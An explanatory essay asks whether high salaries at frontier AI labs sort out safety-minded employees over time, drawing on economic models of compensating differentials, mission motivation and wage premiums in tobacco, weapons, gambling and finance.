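# Does high pay at AI labs filter out safety-minded staff over time?

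## What is the claim that high pay filters out safety-minded staff?

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. They pay some of the highest salaries in any industry, and some of their own researchers think the work could end in disaster. The worry is that if the pay is high enough to fill the jobs anyway, the people least troubled by the danger will tend to take them and stay. After some years, fewer of the staff will mind the danger, and the company may take risks that its earlier staff would have resisted.

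A cruder version of the idea is that high pay buys people off. Kovarik's *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that any salary overrides a preference for staying at home, and that a very large one might override a reluctance to gamble with the world. High pay would then bring reluctant people in, whereas the filtering claim is about which people join and which of them are still there five years later.

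### Why the work is contested

Contested work is legal work that a substantial share of people think is wrong or harmful, such as making tobacco or weapons. AI is unusual because so much of the alarm comes from the people doing the work. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on getting AI systems to do what people intend, publicly agreed but stayed in his job. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarised an Axios story reporting that, by late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release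 their strongest internal models.

Someone can have this worry and still support the work. Anthropic's chief executive was among the 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. Outsiders disagree about how seriously to take the fears. VandeHei and Allen note that critics call them hype, meant to raise valuations and to invite rules that favour the incumbents. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) want tighter oversight rather than panic. Which side is right about the danger matters little for who takes the jobs, because people choose jobs based on what they believe.

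Safety-minded staff are employees who give serious weight to severe harm from AI and would make a personal sacrifice to reduce it. The willingness to sacrifice matters because people can worry about harm without giving anything up to reduce it. Coxon meets this condition, since he gave up his equity (his stake in the company) to leave, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

### Adam Smith's opera-singers

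The claim draws on Adam Smith's observation in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that wages vary with how pleasant, clean and honourable a job is. A collier earned more than a blacksmith because the work was dirtier and more dangerous. A butcher's trade was "brutal and odious" and paid better than most common trades, and the public executioner earned the most for the amount of work done. Economists call extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job a compensating differential.

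Smith's remark on performers bears most closely on AI. Actors, opera singers and opera dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" in his day, he wrote, because their talents were rare and beautiful and because the public thought it discreditable to use them for money. He predicted that if public opinion changed, more people would apply and competition would lower the pay, because many people had the talent but thought it beneath them to use it for money.

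Smith's insight is hard to apply to AI researchers for the same reason it is hard to apply to singers. Nobody can tell from a singer's total fee how much pays for the voice and how much for the disgrace. Smith also thought that admired professions pay less than they otherwise would because of the honour they bring. Lab jobs bring some honour too. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists prestige alongside pay among their attractions.

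A person's *moral cost* is the extra pay they would need before taking a job they object to. The *moral premium* is the part of a job's pay that compensates for moral objection or stigma. Suppose three equally good engineers could each earn $400,000 elsewhere (the numbers are invented). Ruth has no objection to working at a lab, Omar would want another $50,000, and Lena another $300,000. A lab that needs two of them and pays everyone the same has to offer $450,000. Omar is the *marginal worker*, the last person the lab must attract, so the pay he requires sets the wage. Ruth also gets the $50,000 moral premium, though she would have taken the job without it. Lena doesn't take the job because $450,000 is less than the $700,000 she would need.

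*Sorting* is the process by which people with different values end up in different jobs, as Lena and Ruth just did. Sorting and the premium can occur separately. If the lab wants only one engineer, it can hire Ruth at $400,000, and there is full sorting with no premium. If all three engineers want the same extra $50,000, the lab pays a premium but no sorting happens, because the engineers don't differ. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) treat the two as separate hypotheses in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*.

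*Socialisation* is a change that the workplace causes in a person's values or conduct. Omar takes the job with misgivings, likes his colleagues, and three years later has no misgivings left. From outside, his lab looks the same as one that only ever hired people like Ruth. 80,000 Hours warns its readers that the people around them can lead them to take the risks less seriously. Hiring different people could help a lab whose problem is sorting, but a lab that socialises its staff would change the new hires too.

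### Four links, each of which can fail

The full claim is a chain:

1. Lab pay contains a moral premium.
2. People with lower moral costs take the jobs, or keep them.
3. The mix of staff shifts over time.
4. The shift changes what the lab does.

The obvious alternative to the first link is a *scarcity rent*, which is pay above a worker's next best offer that comes from rare skill or a rich employer and not from any drawback of the job. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* discusses an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen that small differences in ability produce large differences in pay where one person's work can reach a huge market. That would explain high pay for AI researchers even if everyone approved of their work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for a few elite researchers had pushed packages into the hundreds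 of millions of dollars. If scarcity fully explains the high pay, people may still sort themselves by values, as in the case where the lab hires only Ruth, but the pay is not evidence that they do.

The second link could fail because high pay also gives people a reason to stay. 80,000 Hours uses the phrase "golden handcuffs" for packages that reward staying and lead some people to leave later than they think they should. Some of those people will be worried about safety. The link could also hold for reasons that have little to do with money. In the comments under Kovarik's essay, an OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao wrote that many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that people who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. This is one person's impression.

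The third link requires more than departures, because a lab that replaces ten worried people with ten equally worried people hasn't changed its mix of staff. Growth can change the mix without any filter. The same researcher said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and that newcomers brought the habits of Google or Amazon. A lab of 100 people that doubles three times has 800, so even if nobody leaves, the original staff are one in eight. Small shifts might also lead to larger ones. *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, a post about charities in the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI), argues that people tend to hire people like themselves, so less committed staff could slowly become the majority.

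Kovarik's essay attacks the fourth link most directly, arguing that a company can act in ways that every one of its employees would reject. Managers may share worrying information with only a few people, and an employee who objects alone risks being fired while achieving little. On that view, a lab full of cautious people could behave much like a lab full of reckless ones. Alternatively, a few employees may matter a great deal. Curi describes a small group of top researchers who openly challenged company strategy in 2026 and seem to have shifted it. If *voice*, the attempt to change an employer from inside, works mainly through people like that, the average employee's values hardly matter compared with those of a few dozen researchers.

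### Two kinds of safety-minded people

Minding the danger is different from objecting to the job, but this distinction has been missing from the argument so far. Much of the disagreement about the claim stems from it.

Some people who fear AI think that joining a lab reduces the danger. One is Carlsmith, a philosopher who left a grant-making foundation to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks that Anthropic might play an important part in such a catastrophe, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk. He joined because he expects to do some good there and, on balance, would rather the company existed than not.

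Others think that helping to build these systems is wrong. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers "No" to the question of whether to work at a frontier lab. It argues that the labs' main product is research that hastens superhuman machines, that most of their safety work enables or excuses further scaling, and that people who join expecting to resist the incentives will probably fail. A person can also refuse such work for reasons unrelated to its effects. 80,000 Hours observes that common-sense morality gives you a strong reason not to do harmful work yourself, even if somebody else would do it anyway.

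Carlsmith's moral cost may be zero. He needs no extra pay to overcome an objection, and might well have taken the job for less. Yet he is more worried about AI than most people who would turn the job down. So even if the second link held perfectly and every post went to someone with a low moral cost, the lab could still be full of people who take the danger seriously. The claim therefore needs a further assumption, that the people who object to the job are mostly the same people who fear the technology. That may be true of tobacco, but it is much less obvious for AI.

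Schneider and colleagues illustrate the general point with tobacco and guns. Someone who wants to limit the harm from cigarettes could join a cigarette company and design a safer product. If most conscientious workers reasoned this way, contested industries would attract them and could even pay less than other employers. But if people don't want to be involved, even where they could do good from inside, the usual prediction of higher pay and less scrupulous staff holds.

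Accepting the money is also weak evidence of which kind of person someone is. Carlsmith took equity in Anthropic, acknowledged that it could bias him, and said that he gave weight to what he could donate and to ordinary things such as security and family. A commenter on the post about charity salaries argued similarly that some very committed people would refuse a low salary, while some people who would accept one aren't very committed.

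The two groups also affect each other. A critic commenting on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, another forum post, asked whether its author wanted the labs to fill their safety jobs with less capable or less worried people. If people who refuse these jobs leave them to others who care less about safety, their refusals help produce the sorting that the claim predicts. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* rejects this "better me than the alternative" reasoning, mainly on the grounds that one more safety-minded hire is unlikely to achieve much against the pressure to ship products.

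The phrase "over time" applies mostly to people who join in hope and then lose it, since those who refuse from the start were never on staff. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. It says that they knew about the danger beforehand, that some joined because of it, and that they later lost trust in the companies. Coxon's work at first felt to him like any other mathematical research, but by the end he was afraid of the next models he would help to train. Moral objections to the work can therefore grow after hiring, and testing the claim means finding out whether people then leave, stay for the money, or stay and argue.

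### What evidence would settle it

The ideal study would measure the values of everyone a lab offers a job, at the time of the offer, including those who turn it down, and would keep their answers from the lab. It would ask separately how dangerous each person thinks AI is and how much extra pay they would want before helping to build it, because one answer doesn't imply the other. Choices with real money at stake would be better than a questionnaire, since anyone can claim to be worried. Researchers would also record the lab's offer and the best rival offer, to distinguish extra pay that compensates for moral objections from extra pay that reflects scarce skills.

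Researchers would then follow these people for years and repeat the same measurements to distinguish sorting, in which worried people leave, from socialisation, in which they stay and their answers change. They would have to compare departure dates with vesting schedules, which determine when employees come to own their promised shares, because someone who has decided to leave may wait for the next instalment. It would help a great deal if some offers were higher than others by chance. Otherwise, a lab that pays more may also differ in its reputation or safety record, and researchers couldn't tell whether pay or one of those differences had attracted or repelled staff.

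The fourth link would still be hard to test. The study would have to track decisions, such as whether a lab delayed a release or how much computing power it gave to safety research, and compare labs or teams whose staff had changed for reasons unrelated to those decisions. Even perfect records would leave few independent cases, because there are only a few frontier labs and they watch and copy one another.

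Nobody has measured the moral concern of staff at any AI lab when they were hired and then followed them over time. The public record consists of salary figures, résumés, open letters and statements from people who explained why they left. It contains almost nothing about people who declined an offer or left without explanation.

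## When does higher pay attract people with fewer moral objections?

Suppose a lab raises its salaries and changes nothing else. Everyone who was willing to work there before is still willing, and some people who used to refuse now accept. If they had refused because they objected to the work, the raise has brought in people with stronger objections than the existing staff. If they had refused because they didn't care enough about the lab's aims to take a pay cut, it has brought in less committed people. Higher pay can therefore shift the mix of staff in either direction, depending on why people were turning the job down.

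### Who accepts a contested job

Schneider and colleagues start from a simple rule. A person accepts a job if

wage − effort cost − (moral concern × perceived immorality) ≥ outside option

The outside option is the value of the person's best alternative. The effort cost covers whatever is tiring or unpleasant about the job apart from its morality. Moral concern differs from person to person and can be zero but not negative, so nobody in the model likes a job for being immoral. Perceived immorality is a feature of the job. A person's moral cost for a job is their moral concern multiplied by the job's perceived immorality, so someone with twice the concern needs twice the compensation for it.

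Rearranging the rule shows who takes the job:

moral concern ≤ (wage − effort cost − outside option) ÷ perceived immorality

Everyone whose concern is at or below the figure on the right accepts the job and everyone else refuses, so the model predicts sorting. It also predicts a wage premium. When a job starts to look worse, the figure on the right falls and fewer people accept at the old wage. The model assumes that immoral work is at least as profitable for employers as other work, so they still want the staff and have to raise the wage to get them.

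The pay premium disappears if people with almost no moral concern can fill all the jobs, as Ruth could when the lab wanted only one engineer, but the lab still ends up hiring the people who object least. Ordinary pay at a lab would therefore be poor evidence that its staff have as many moral objections as other people.

### Higher pay brings in more reluctant people

Suppose 1,000 candidates could each earn $300,000 elsewhere for equally hard work. The extra pay they would need to overcome their moral objections to working at a lab ranges evenly from $0 to $400,000, with an average of $200,000. A lab that offers $400,000 is paying $100,000 more than their alternatives, so it attracts the 250 candidates who need less than $100,000 extra, and who need $50,000 on average. If the lab offers $500,000, 500 candidates accept, and the average rises to $100,000. At $700,000 everyone accepts, so the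 average among staff is $200,000, the same as among all candidates.

In this example, the objectionable work filters out people with moral objections, and higher pay counteracts this. At any salary below $700,000, the lab's staff have fewer objections than the candidates, but the staff have more objections at a salary of $500,000 than at $400,000.

A lab can still have both high pay and staff with few moral objections, because an employer with objectionable work has to pay more. Suppose the lab's next model looks much more dangerous and every candidate's moral cost doubles, so the costs now range from 0 to $800,000. At $500,000, only a quarter of the candidates would accept. The lab has to pay $700,000 to keep the same half, and the extra $200,000 doesn't change who works there. Someone comparing this lab with an ordinary software company would see very high pay and staff with unusually few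 moral objections, and might wrongly conclude that the higher pay had attracted such people.

The average moral cost of those 500 people has doubled to $200,000, although their values haven't changed. Moral cost measures a person's objection to a particular job. If researchers asked lab staff how much extra pay they needed, and the answers rose over several years, the staff might have become more scrupulous or the work might have begun to seem worse.

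The salary matters less than the gap between it and the alternatives. If other employers raise their pay to $400,000 while the lab stays at $500,000, the gap halves and only a quarter of the original candidates accept. If a researcher's best alternative is another frontier lab with equally worrying work, her moral objections apply equally to both jobs and don't affect her choice. A bidding war between the two labs can then decide which one she joins, however strong her objections are.

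### When candidates see the lab as a mission

*Mission motivation* is the willingness to work for less pay at an organisation because of what it does. It enters the acceptance rule like a moral cost with the sign reversed. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), study it mainly in schools, charities and government offices, but they note that for-profit companies can have missions too, such as the Body Shop, a cosmetics company that opposed animal testing.

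In their model, a worker's effort sets the chance that a project succeeds. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. When workers have poor alternatives, the employer's best bonus is half the gap between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker. Suppose success is worth $600,000 to a charity. A worker who cares only about money gets a $300,000 bonus and, let's say, succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who finds effort equally hard but values the success itself at $200,000 gets a $200,000 bonus and succeeds 40% of the time. Because the motivated worker accepts a smaller bonus and succeeds more often, employers and workers who share a mission both have reason to find each other.

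Besley and Ghatak assume that each side can see what the other cares about. An employer that can't see this has to consider what kind of person its salary will attract. Suppose again that 1,000 candidates could each earn $300,000 elsewhere, but now value the lab's mission at amounts ranging evenly from $0 to $200,000. A lab that pays $200,000 attracts the half who value the mission at more than $100,000, and on average they value it at $150,000. If the lab pays $300,000, everyone accepts and the average falls to $100,000. Raising pay further doesn't change the average, because even people who don't value the mission would already accept at $300,000.

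Delfgaauw and Dur (2002), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, find the same tendency when a single employer advertises a job. A higher advertised wage makes the employer more likely to fill the post, but the extra applicants are less motivated. A wage that only the keenest person would accept may leave the post empty, because that person may never see the advertisement. The employer also has to guarantee a wage in advance. Applying takes effort, and without a guarantee nobody applies, because applicants expect the employer to take advantage of their enthusiasm by offering the least they would accept. The best wage to guarantee is often high enough to attract some people who aren't the most motivated.

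Whether higher pay makes lab staff more or less safety-minded therefore depends on how safety-minded people see the lab. Higher pay brings in more of them if they think the lab does harm. But if they see its work as a mission, they would have joined for less pay, and raising it brings in people who care less about the mission.

### Both kinds of candidate at once

A real lab faces both kinds, because safety-minded people include Carlsmith as well as those who think that building these systems is wrong. Imagine 400 candidates who could all earn $300,000 elsewhere. Half of them have no strong feelings about AI. Another 100 are safety-minded and value the lab's mission at between 0 and $200,000, and the remaining 100 are safety-minded and have moral costs between 0 and $400,000. If each range is even, these are the people who accept:

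| Lab's offer | No strong feelings | Safety-minded, see a mission | Safety-minded, see a harm | Safety-minded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| $300,000 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 33% |
| $400,000 | 200 | 100 | 25 | 38% |
| $500,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 43% |
| $700,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The safety-minded share drops sharply when the lab's pay starts to match other employers', then climbs slowly as pay becomes high enough for people to join despite their objections. A lab that began by paying less than its rivals and later caught up would see this sharp drop, and its early staff might reasonably blame the raises for the change in their colleagues. But if the lab already pays more than its staff could earn elsewhere, another raise would, in this example, slightly increase the safety-minded share.

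People can also move from one column to another after they join. Besley and Ghatak use "mission drift" for the danger that an employer later changes its aims, which makes committed people harder to recruit and can discourage those already there. The acceptance rule also applies to staying, so higher pay can keep a worried person on the staff. Someone who has come to see the lab's work as harmful, with a moral cost of $150,000, would leave if the lab paid $400,000 and stay if it paid $500,000.

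### What could reverse the result

The argument so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. But some people care more about money than others, and those people may also care less about harm. Suppose that Ben worries about a lab's work twice as much as Ann does and cares half as much about money. If Ann would take the job for an extra $50,000, Ben would need $200,000. This makes the filter stronger, because the people who worry most are also the hardest to persuade with money. But Ann still accepts a lower offer than Ben does, so raising the offer further still brings in the more worried person.

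Higher pay can lower, rather than raise, the average moral cost among those who accept if people who care a lot about money have already found better-paid jobs. In the earlier example, 1,000 candidates had moral costs between $0 and $400,000. If we add 1,000 financial traders who earn $450,000 and have no objection to AI work, an offer of $400,000 attracts none of the traders, and the 250 people who accept have an average moral cost of $50,000. An offer of $500,000 attracts half the original candidates and all the traders, who had refused the lower offer because of the pay, so the average falls to about $33,000. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by moral concern is only partial when people also differ in their alternatives, their productivity or how hard they find the work.

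Barigozzi and Raggi (2017) ask whether the higher wages that employers may need to attract skilled applicants also attract less motivated ones. This could happen even without greed, if the most skilled people, who tend to have the best alternatives, cared least about the mission. But differences in employers' productivity can matter more than pay. *Competition and Screening with Skilled and Motivated Workers* models a mission-oriented firm and a profit-oriented firm competing for a worker whose ability and motivation neither can see. If the firms are about equally productive, the mission-oriented one hires the motivated workers, whatever their ability. If one firm is far more productive, it hires every worker, however motivated they are.

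A lab may also have more willing candidates than jobs. Suppose it has 100 jobs for the original 1,000 candidates. If it offers $340,000, exactly 100 people accept, and their average moral cost is $20,000. If it offers $500,000, 500 people accept. Hiring 100 of them at random gives an average moral cost of $100,000, and so does hiring the most skilled, provided skill is unrelated to moral cost. A lab that pays far more than it needs to, perhaps to have the very best researchers to choose from, therefore has a weaker moral filter than a lab that pays the minimum. The filter is also strong if the employer hires whoever asks for the least, as the simulated firms did in Schneider and colleagues' experiments.

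By the same arithmetic, a lab that expands from 100 staff to 500 has to raise its offer from $340,000 to $500,000 and hire people with increasingly strong objections. A lab that attracts people through its mission hires the most committed people first, so as it grows it has to take people who care less about it.

Screening could matter more than any of this. Delfgaauw and Dur find that if the employer can see how motivated applicants are, it hires the most motivated one. A higher wage then costs more but doesn't make the new hire any less committed. If the employer can't tell applicants apart and picks one at random, it will sometimes hire one of the less motivated applicants whom the higher wage attracts. A credible way for applicants to show their motivation can solve this problem, because the motivated ones want to stand out. If anyone can fake the signal, everyone claims to be as motivated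 as possible and the employer learns nothing.

A lab that wanted safety-minded staff could look for years of safety research, which are harder to fake than concern in an interview. Another lab could screen out people who seem likely to resist a product launch. In the mixed group of 400, an offer of $500,000 attracts 150 safety-minded people and 200 others. At that salary, a lab with 150 jobs could fill all of them with safety-minded people or none, depending on how it screens.

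### Wanting less harm done and refusing to take part

In their basic model, Schneider and colleagues assume that people dislike doing immoral work themselves, out of conscience or worry about what others will think. This participation-based objection is why concern keeps people out of contested jobs in the model. A person with a consequence-based objection cares only about how much harm is done, not who does it.

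The two can lead equally worried people to opposite decisions. Suppose Maya and Tom could each earn $300,000 elsewhere, and the lab will fill its vacancy whether or not they apply. Whoever takes the job can make the lab's product somewhat safer, at a personal cost of $20,000 in extra work and arguments with managers.

Maya cares only about consequences and values the safety improvement at $120,000. After subtracting the $20,000, she is $100,000 better off for having the chance to make it, so she would take the job for $200,000. She would need $260,000 if she cared half as much and the full $300,000 if she didn't care at all, so the lab can hire her more easily when she is more worried.

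Tom earns $300,000 in his current job. He objects to taking part in the new one, and this moral cost adds $200,000 to the pay he would need, for a total of $500,000. Being able to make the product safer would take $120,000 off that, but he would want $20,000 for the trouble involved, so he would need $400,000. If he cared half as much, he would need only $360,000. His concern therefore makes him harder to hire, even when he can do some good in the job.

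Maya reasons like someone who joins a cigarette company to design a safer product. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that polluting companies have much more room to reduce their environmental impact than green ones, so a person who cares only about results might do more good at a polluter. In their own laboratory test, however, the more concerned participants tended to avoid harmful work, as Tom would, even when someone else would do it anyway.

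Maya's decision also depends on what she believes about the lab. She could refuse even a very large salary if she thinks that the job would stay empty without her and that her work would speed up something dangerous, or if she expects managers to ignore her advice. 80,000 Hours asks its readers to think in roughly this way. It tells them that a job at a frontier lab may be the most useful thing some of them could do, but that some of these jobs may be extremely harmful, and it urges them to be willing to leave if they conclude that the work is harmful. Two people who are equally afraid of AI can follow this advice and reach opposite decisions, and one person can change their mind within a year. Tom's reluctance doesn't depend on whether someone else would take the job or whether managers would listen to him, so only the participation-based objection reliably keeps concerned people out.

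Very high pay might attract someone like Maya more than it attracts her less concerned colleagues, because she could give the money away. Schneider and colleagues point out that a person who wants to earn as much as possible for charity should prefer whichever job pays more, even if it is immoral. Besley and Ghatak doubt that donating is a full substitute for working for a cause, partly because people care about being personally involved. Tom also cares about his personal involvement, but he gives up money to avoid it.

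Maya also has to keep judging whether the lab does more good than harm while it pays her, a problem Tom largely avoids. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith responds to the bias that his equity might cause by trying to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. A commenter asked why he was taking shares at all, arguing that someone whose job is to evaluate Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if he concludes that further training is unsafe.

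## How much extra do tobacco, weapons, gambling and finance pay?

Tobacco companies, weapons makers, casinos and banks tend to pay more than other employers for similar workers. In Switzerland the gap runs from about 13% in gambling to about 33% in tobacco manufacturing. It's hard to tell how much of this compensates people for work they find morally objectionable, because scarce skills, high profits and legal risk would also produce a gap. The same problem applies to AI labs, but the older industries are easier to study because researchers can compare many employers over many years.

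### Swiss wages

Schneider and colleagues tested whether industries pay more when people consider them more immoral. Before looking at wages, each of the three authors marked the industries in the Swiss Labor Force Survey that they expected most people to see as partly immoral. They all marked the same six: weapons and ammunition, tobacco manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling, gambling, banking and credit granting. They added five comparison industries whose workers had similar levels of education, such as tea and coffee processing to compare with tobacco, and nine more that employ many people. Then 177 university students in Zurich rated all twenty from −1 (very moral) to 1 (very immoral). Weapons scored 0.71 and gambling 0.42. Banking scored 0.11, about the same as perfume wholesaling.

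The authors compared these ratings with hourly wages from 32,638 survey responses between 2010 and 2016. Wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation (a measure of the ratings' spread) of perceived immorality. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 6.7% to 22.9%. The authors adjusted for age, sex, marital status, education, nationality, years at the firm, working hours, managerial duties, region, year, and the industry's size and sales per employee, but not for occupation. If weapons makers employ more engineers than coffee processors do, they may appear to pay a premium even when they pay engineers the going rate.

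Researchers who choose which industries to study might unintentionally pick well-paid ones. Schneider and colleagues therefore asked five research assistants, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to choose the most moral and most immoral industries from a list of 394. The researchers took the top five of each and added 40 others at random. With ratings from 45 students, the premium per standard deviation was 7.4% (interval 2.0% to 12.9%). With ratings from 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland, it was 9.1% (5.3% to 13.0%). The two groups mostly agreed about what was immoral, although only the students disapproved of meat processing.

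The 14.8% estimate is the least reliable of the three. Some industries have far more survey responses than others, and weighting each industry by its actual size lowers the estimate to about 7.7%. The same weighting raises the other two slightly, to about 9.5%. A premium of 8% to 10% per standard deviation therefore summarizes the Swiss results better than 14.8% does.

The large number of responses can also make the estimates look more precise than they are. The first estimate compares only twenty industries, and anything peculiar to weapons makers affects all their workers at once. The reported intervals allow for this, but the usual statistical correction works poorly with so few industries.

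The result may also come partly or wholly from low pay in the industries rated most moral, which include primary schools, fire services, hospitals and care homes. If teachers and carers earn less because governments hold down their pay, or because they will accept less for work they value, wages will rise with perceived immorality even if no weapons maker pays extra to make up for moral objections.

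### Finance pays well without much stigma

One way around this is to compare each contested industry directly with the rest of the economy. Schneider and colleagues did so with about 237,000 survey responses and most of the same adjustments:

| Industry | Students' immorality rating | Extra hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and ammunition | 0.71 | 16% |
| Tobacco manufacturing | 0.47 | 33% |
| Tobacco wholesaling | 0.44 | 32% |
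| Gambling and betting | 0.42 | 13% |
| Credit granting | 0.15 | 33% |
| Banking | 0.11 | 30% |

(The authors give the range for the first four as 12% to 29%, which reads the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. The table converts them exactly, as the authors did for their headline figures.)

All six industries pay more than the rest, which fits the theory. But weapons makers, which students rated the most immoral by a wide margin, pay a much smaller premium than banks do. In the later survey of the general public, banking's average rating was −0.01, almost exactly neutral, so stigma seems unlikely to explain its 30% premium. Whatever else raises pay in banking could also be raising it in tobacco.

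Skill is one possible explanation. The Swiss adjustment sorts education into three bands, and the top one includes both higher vocational training and university degrees, so it groups a bank's mathematicians with people who have quite different qualifications. Banks that make a lot of money per employee may also share some of it with staff, whatever those staff could earn elsewhere. The study adjusted for sales per employee but not for profits. Risk might matter as well. *Social stigma and executive compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) cites work by the economists Philippon and Reshef linking higher pay to more uncertain incomes.

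Better data could separate these explanations. If banks pay for skill, their recruits should have been unusually able before they joined, as measured by school tests, for instance. If banks share profits, receptionists and cleaners at the richest banks should earn more than those elsewhere. If the extra pay compensates for stigma, it should grow after a scandal that makes people think worse of bankers. The Swiss comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, so finance is weak evidence for a moral premium despite its high pay.

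The adjustments for worker and job characteristics give some idea of how much unmeasured differences could matter. People in weapons manufacturing earned 41% more than everyone else before the adjustments but only 16% more afterwards, so most of the apparent premium came from who worked there and in what kind of job. In gambling, the adjustments raised the gap from 3% to 13%. It is therefore impossible to know in advance whether adjusting for more characteristics would raise or lower a gap.

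### American executives

Novak and Bilinski studied top executives at US companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 1992 to 2012, excluding financial companies. Executives in tobacco, gambling and alcohol earned about $279,000 a year more than comparable executives in other industries, equal to 24% of average pay in the sample. The premium is in 1982–84 dollars, so it would be more than twice as large in 2012 dollars.

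The raw gap was much bigger, with average pay of $1.94 million in the three industries and $1.17 million elsewhere. It shrank by nearly two thirds when the authors adjusted for the company's size, growth, profitability and share price, the executive's role and tenure, and how well the board and large shareholders supervised management. They also adjusted for lobbying, in case these companies were paying for political connections.

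The premium was about $643,000 in tobacco, $196,000 in gambling and $186,000 in alcohol, though the alcohol figure is only weakly significant. This is roughly the order one would expect if stigma caused the premium, since the public dislikes tobacco most. Chief executives received the largest premium, but chief financial officers also received one of about $247,000. Novak and Bilinski think this counts against an explanation based on special skills, because a finance chief can do much the same job in any industry. The premium could still come from companies sharing their profits with executives, because a rich company can afford to pay its whole top team more.

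The tobacco figure comes from 220 annual pay records over 21 years, or about ten a year, so the pay practices of one or two companies could affect it.

#### Testing whether stigma is the cause

Tobacco companies differ from others in many ways, so Novak and Bilinski looked for variation in stigma that came from outside the companies. They used each US state's spending per person on smoking prevention as a sign of how much its residents disliked smoking. The premium was larger at tobacco companies headquartered in states that spent more. This is consistent with the stigma explanation, but the test covers only a handful of headquarters, and the states may differ in other ways that affect executive pay.

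Their test for weapons used the April 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, in which a student killed 32 people. They expected the shooting to increase the stigma of making or selling weapons. They found that executive pay at arms companies rose by about $64,000 relative to other companies between 2004–2006 and 2007–2009. When they excluded military suppliers and looked only at firearms businesses, the increase was about $162,000.

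These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Before the shooting, arms executives earned about $72,000 less than comparable executives elsewhere, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The later increase brought them roughly level, so even if the shooting did raise their pay, the broader arms group shows no premium in either period. The later years also include the financial crisis, and companies that sell to governments may have been hurt less by it than most. The Swiss data do show a premium for ordinary employees in weapons manufacturing, but these workers are too different from American arms executives for one result to confirm the other.

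Novak and Bilinski got more persuasive results by following the same people over time. In ten cases, a company outside the three industries bought a business inside one of them. Executives already at the buying company were then paid more, even when the researchers compared each person only with their own earlier pay at the same company. Executives who moved into the three industries also gained more than others who changed jobs, and those who moved out lost a little. Differences in ability can't easily explain these changes, since the person is the same before and after. Higher profits still could, because someone who joins a richer company may get a share of its profits and lose it on leaving.

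A better public image seems to reduce the premium. The premium was about $74,000 at companies with a good record of charity and community work, compared with $323,000 at the others. For a company in a disliked industry, some charitable spending might pay for itself in lower salaries. But companies that give generously may also be easier places to work, which could explain the lower pay instead.

### Damaged careers

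Stigma can hurt an executive's job prospects as well as their peace of mind. Novak and Bilinski found that executives aged 50 or younger who left jobs in tobacco, gambling or alcohol had 68% lower odds of finding another job within five years than those who left other industries. Chief executives in these three industries also sat on 14% fewer outside boards, and those in tobacco sat on 35% fewer. Among chief executives with at least one outside seat, those in the three industries had 63% lower odds of sitting on the board of a very large company.

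None of the chief executives who left the three industries found a new post within five years, but only 9.1% of other chief executives did, so zero out of a small group isn't surprising. The researchers could also track moves only between companies in their database, so an executive who moved to a private or foreign company would appear to have no job. They searched online profiles of former tobacco chiefs for such moves and found none, though several had retired.

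A company may have to pay a stigma premium that does nothing to sort people by their values. Suppose one executive thinks cigarettes are evil and another doesn't care, but a few years at a tobacco company would cost each of them $1 million in later earnings. Both will want that much extra before they join. An AI researcher who expects a lab job to *improve* their prospects would not need this compensation for lost earnings, even if they had strong moral objections.

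In *The price of reputation*, Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) tried to separate the two explanations, career damage and conscience. If executives want extra pay because they fear for their careers, those close to retirement should need less of it, but the researchers found no such reduction. They did find a larger premium for managers with religious or pro-social tendencies, who might find it harder to reconcile the job with how they see themselves. On this evidence, conscience explains more of the premium than career damage does.

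In the simple model, a lab or a tobacco company pays everyone the same wage, so a scrupulous person who joins gets no more than an indifferent colleague. But executives negotiate individually, and those with stronger objections may be able to hold out for more. The highest-paid executives in a contested industry could then be the ones who like the work least. The result also means that some people with strong moral commitments do take these jobs.

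Chen and colleagues disagree with Novak and Bilinski about the form of the extra pay. Chen and colleagues found that executives' pay rises faster with company performance in the three industries than elsewhere. Novak and Bilinski found no sign of this, and found that shares and options made up a smaller part of pay in these industries. If Chen and colleagues are right, part of the premium may compensate executives for less predictable incomes.

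### A European study that found no clear premium

In *Are there any negative career consequences for executives and directors*, Osiichuk (2022) examined the same three industries using data on 1,391 listed companies in 21 EU countries from 2005 to 2020, and concluded that their executives received no pay premium.

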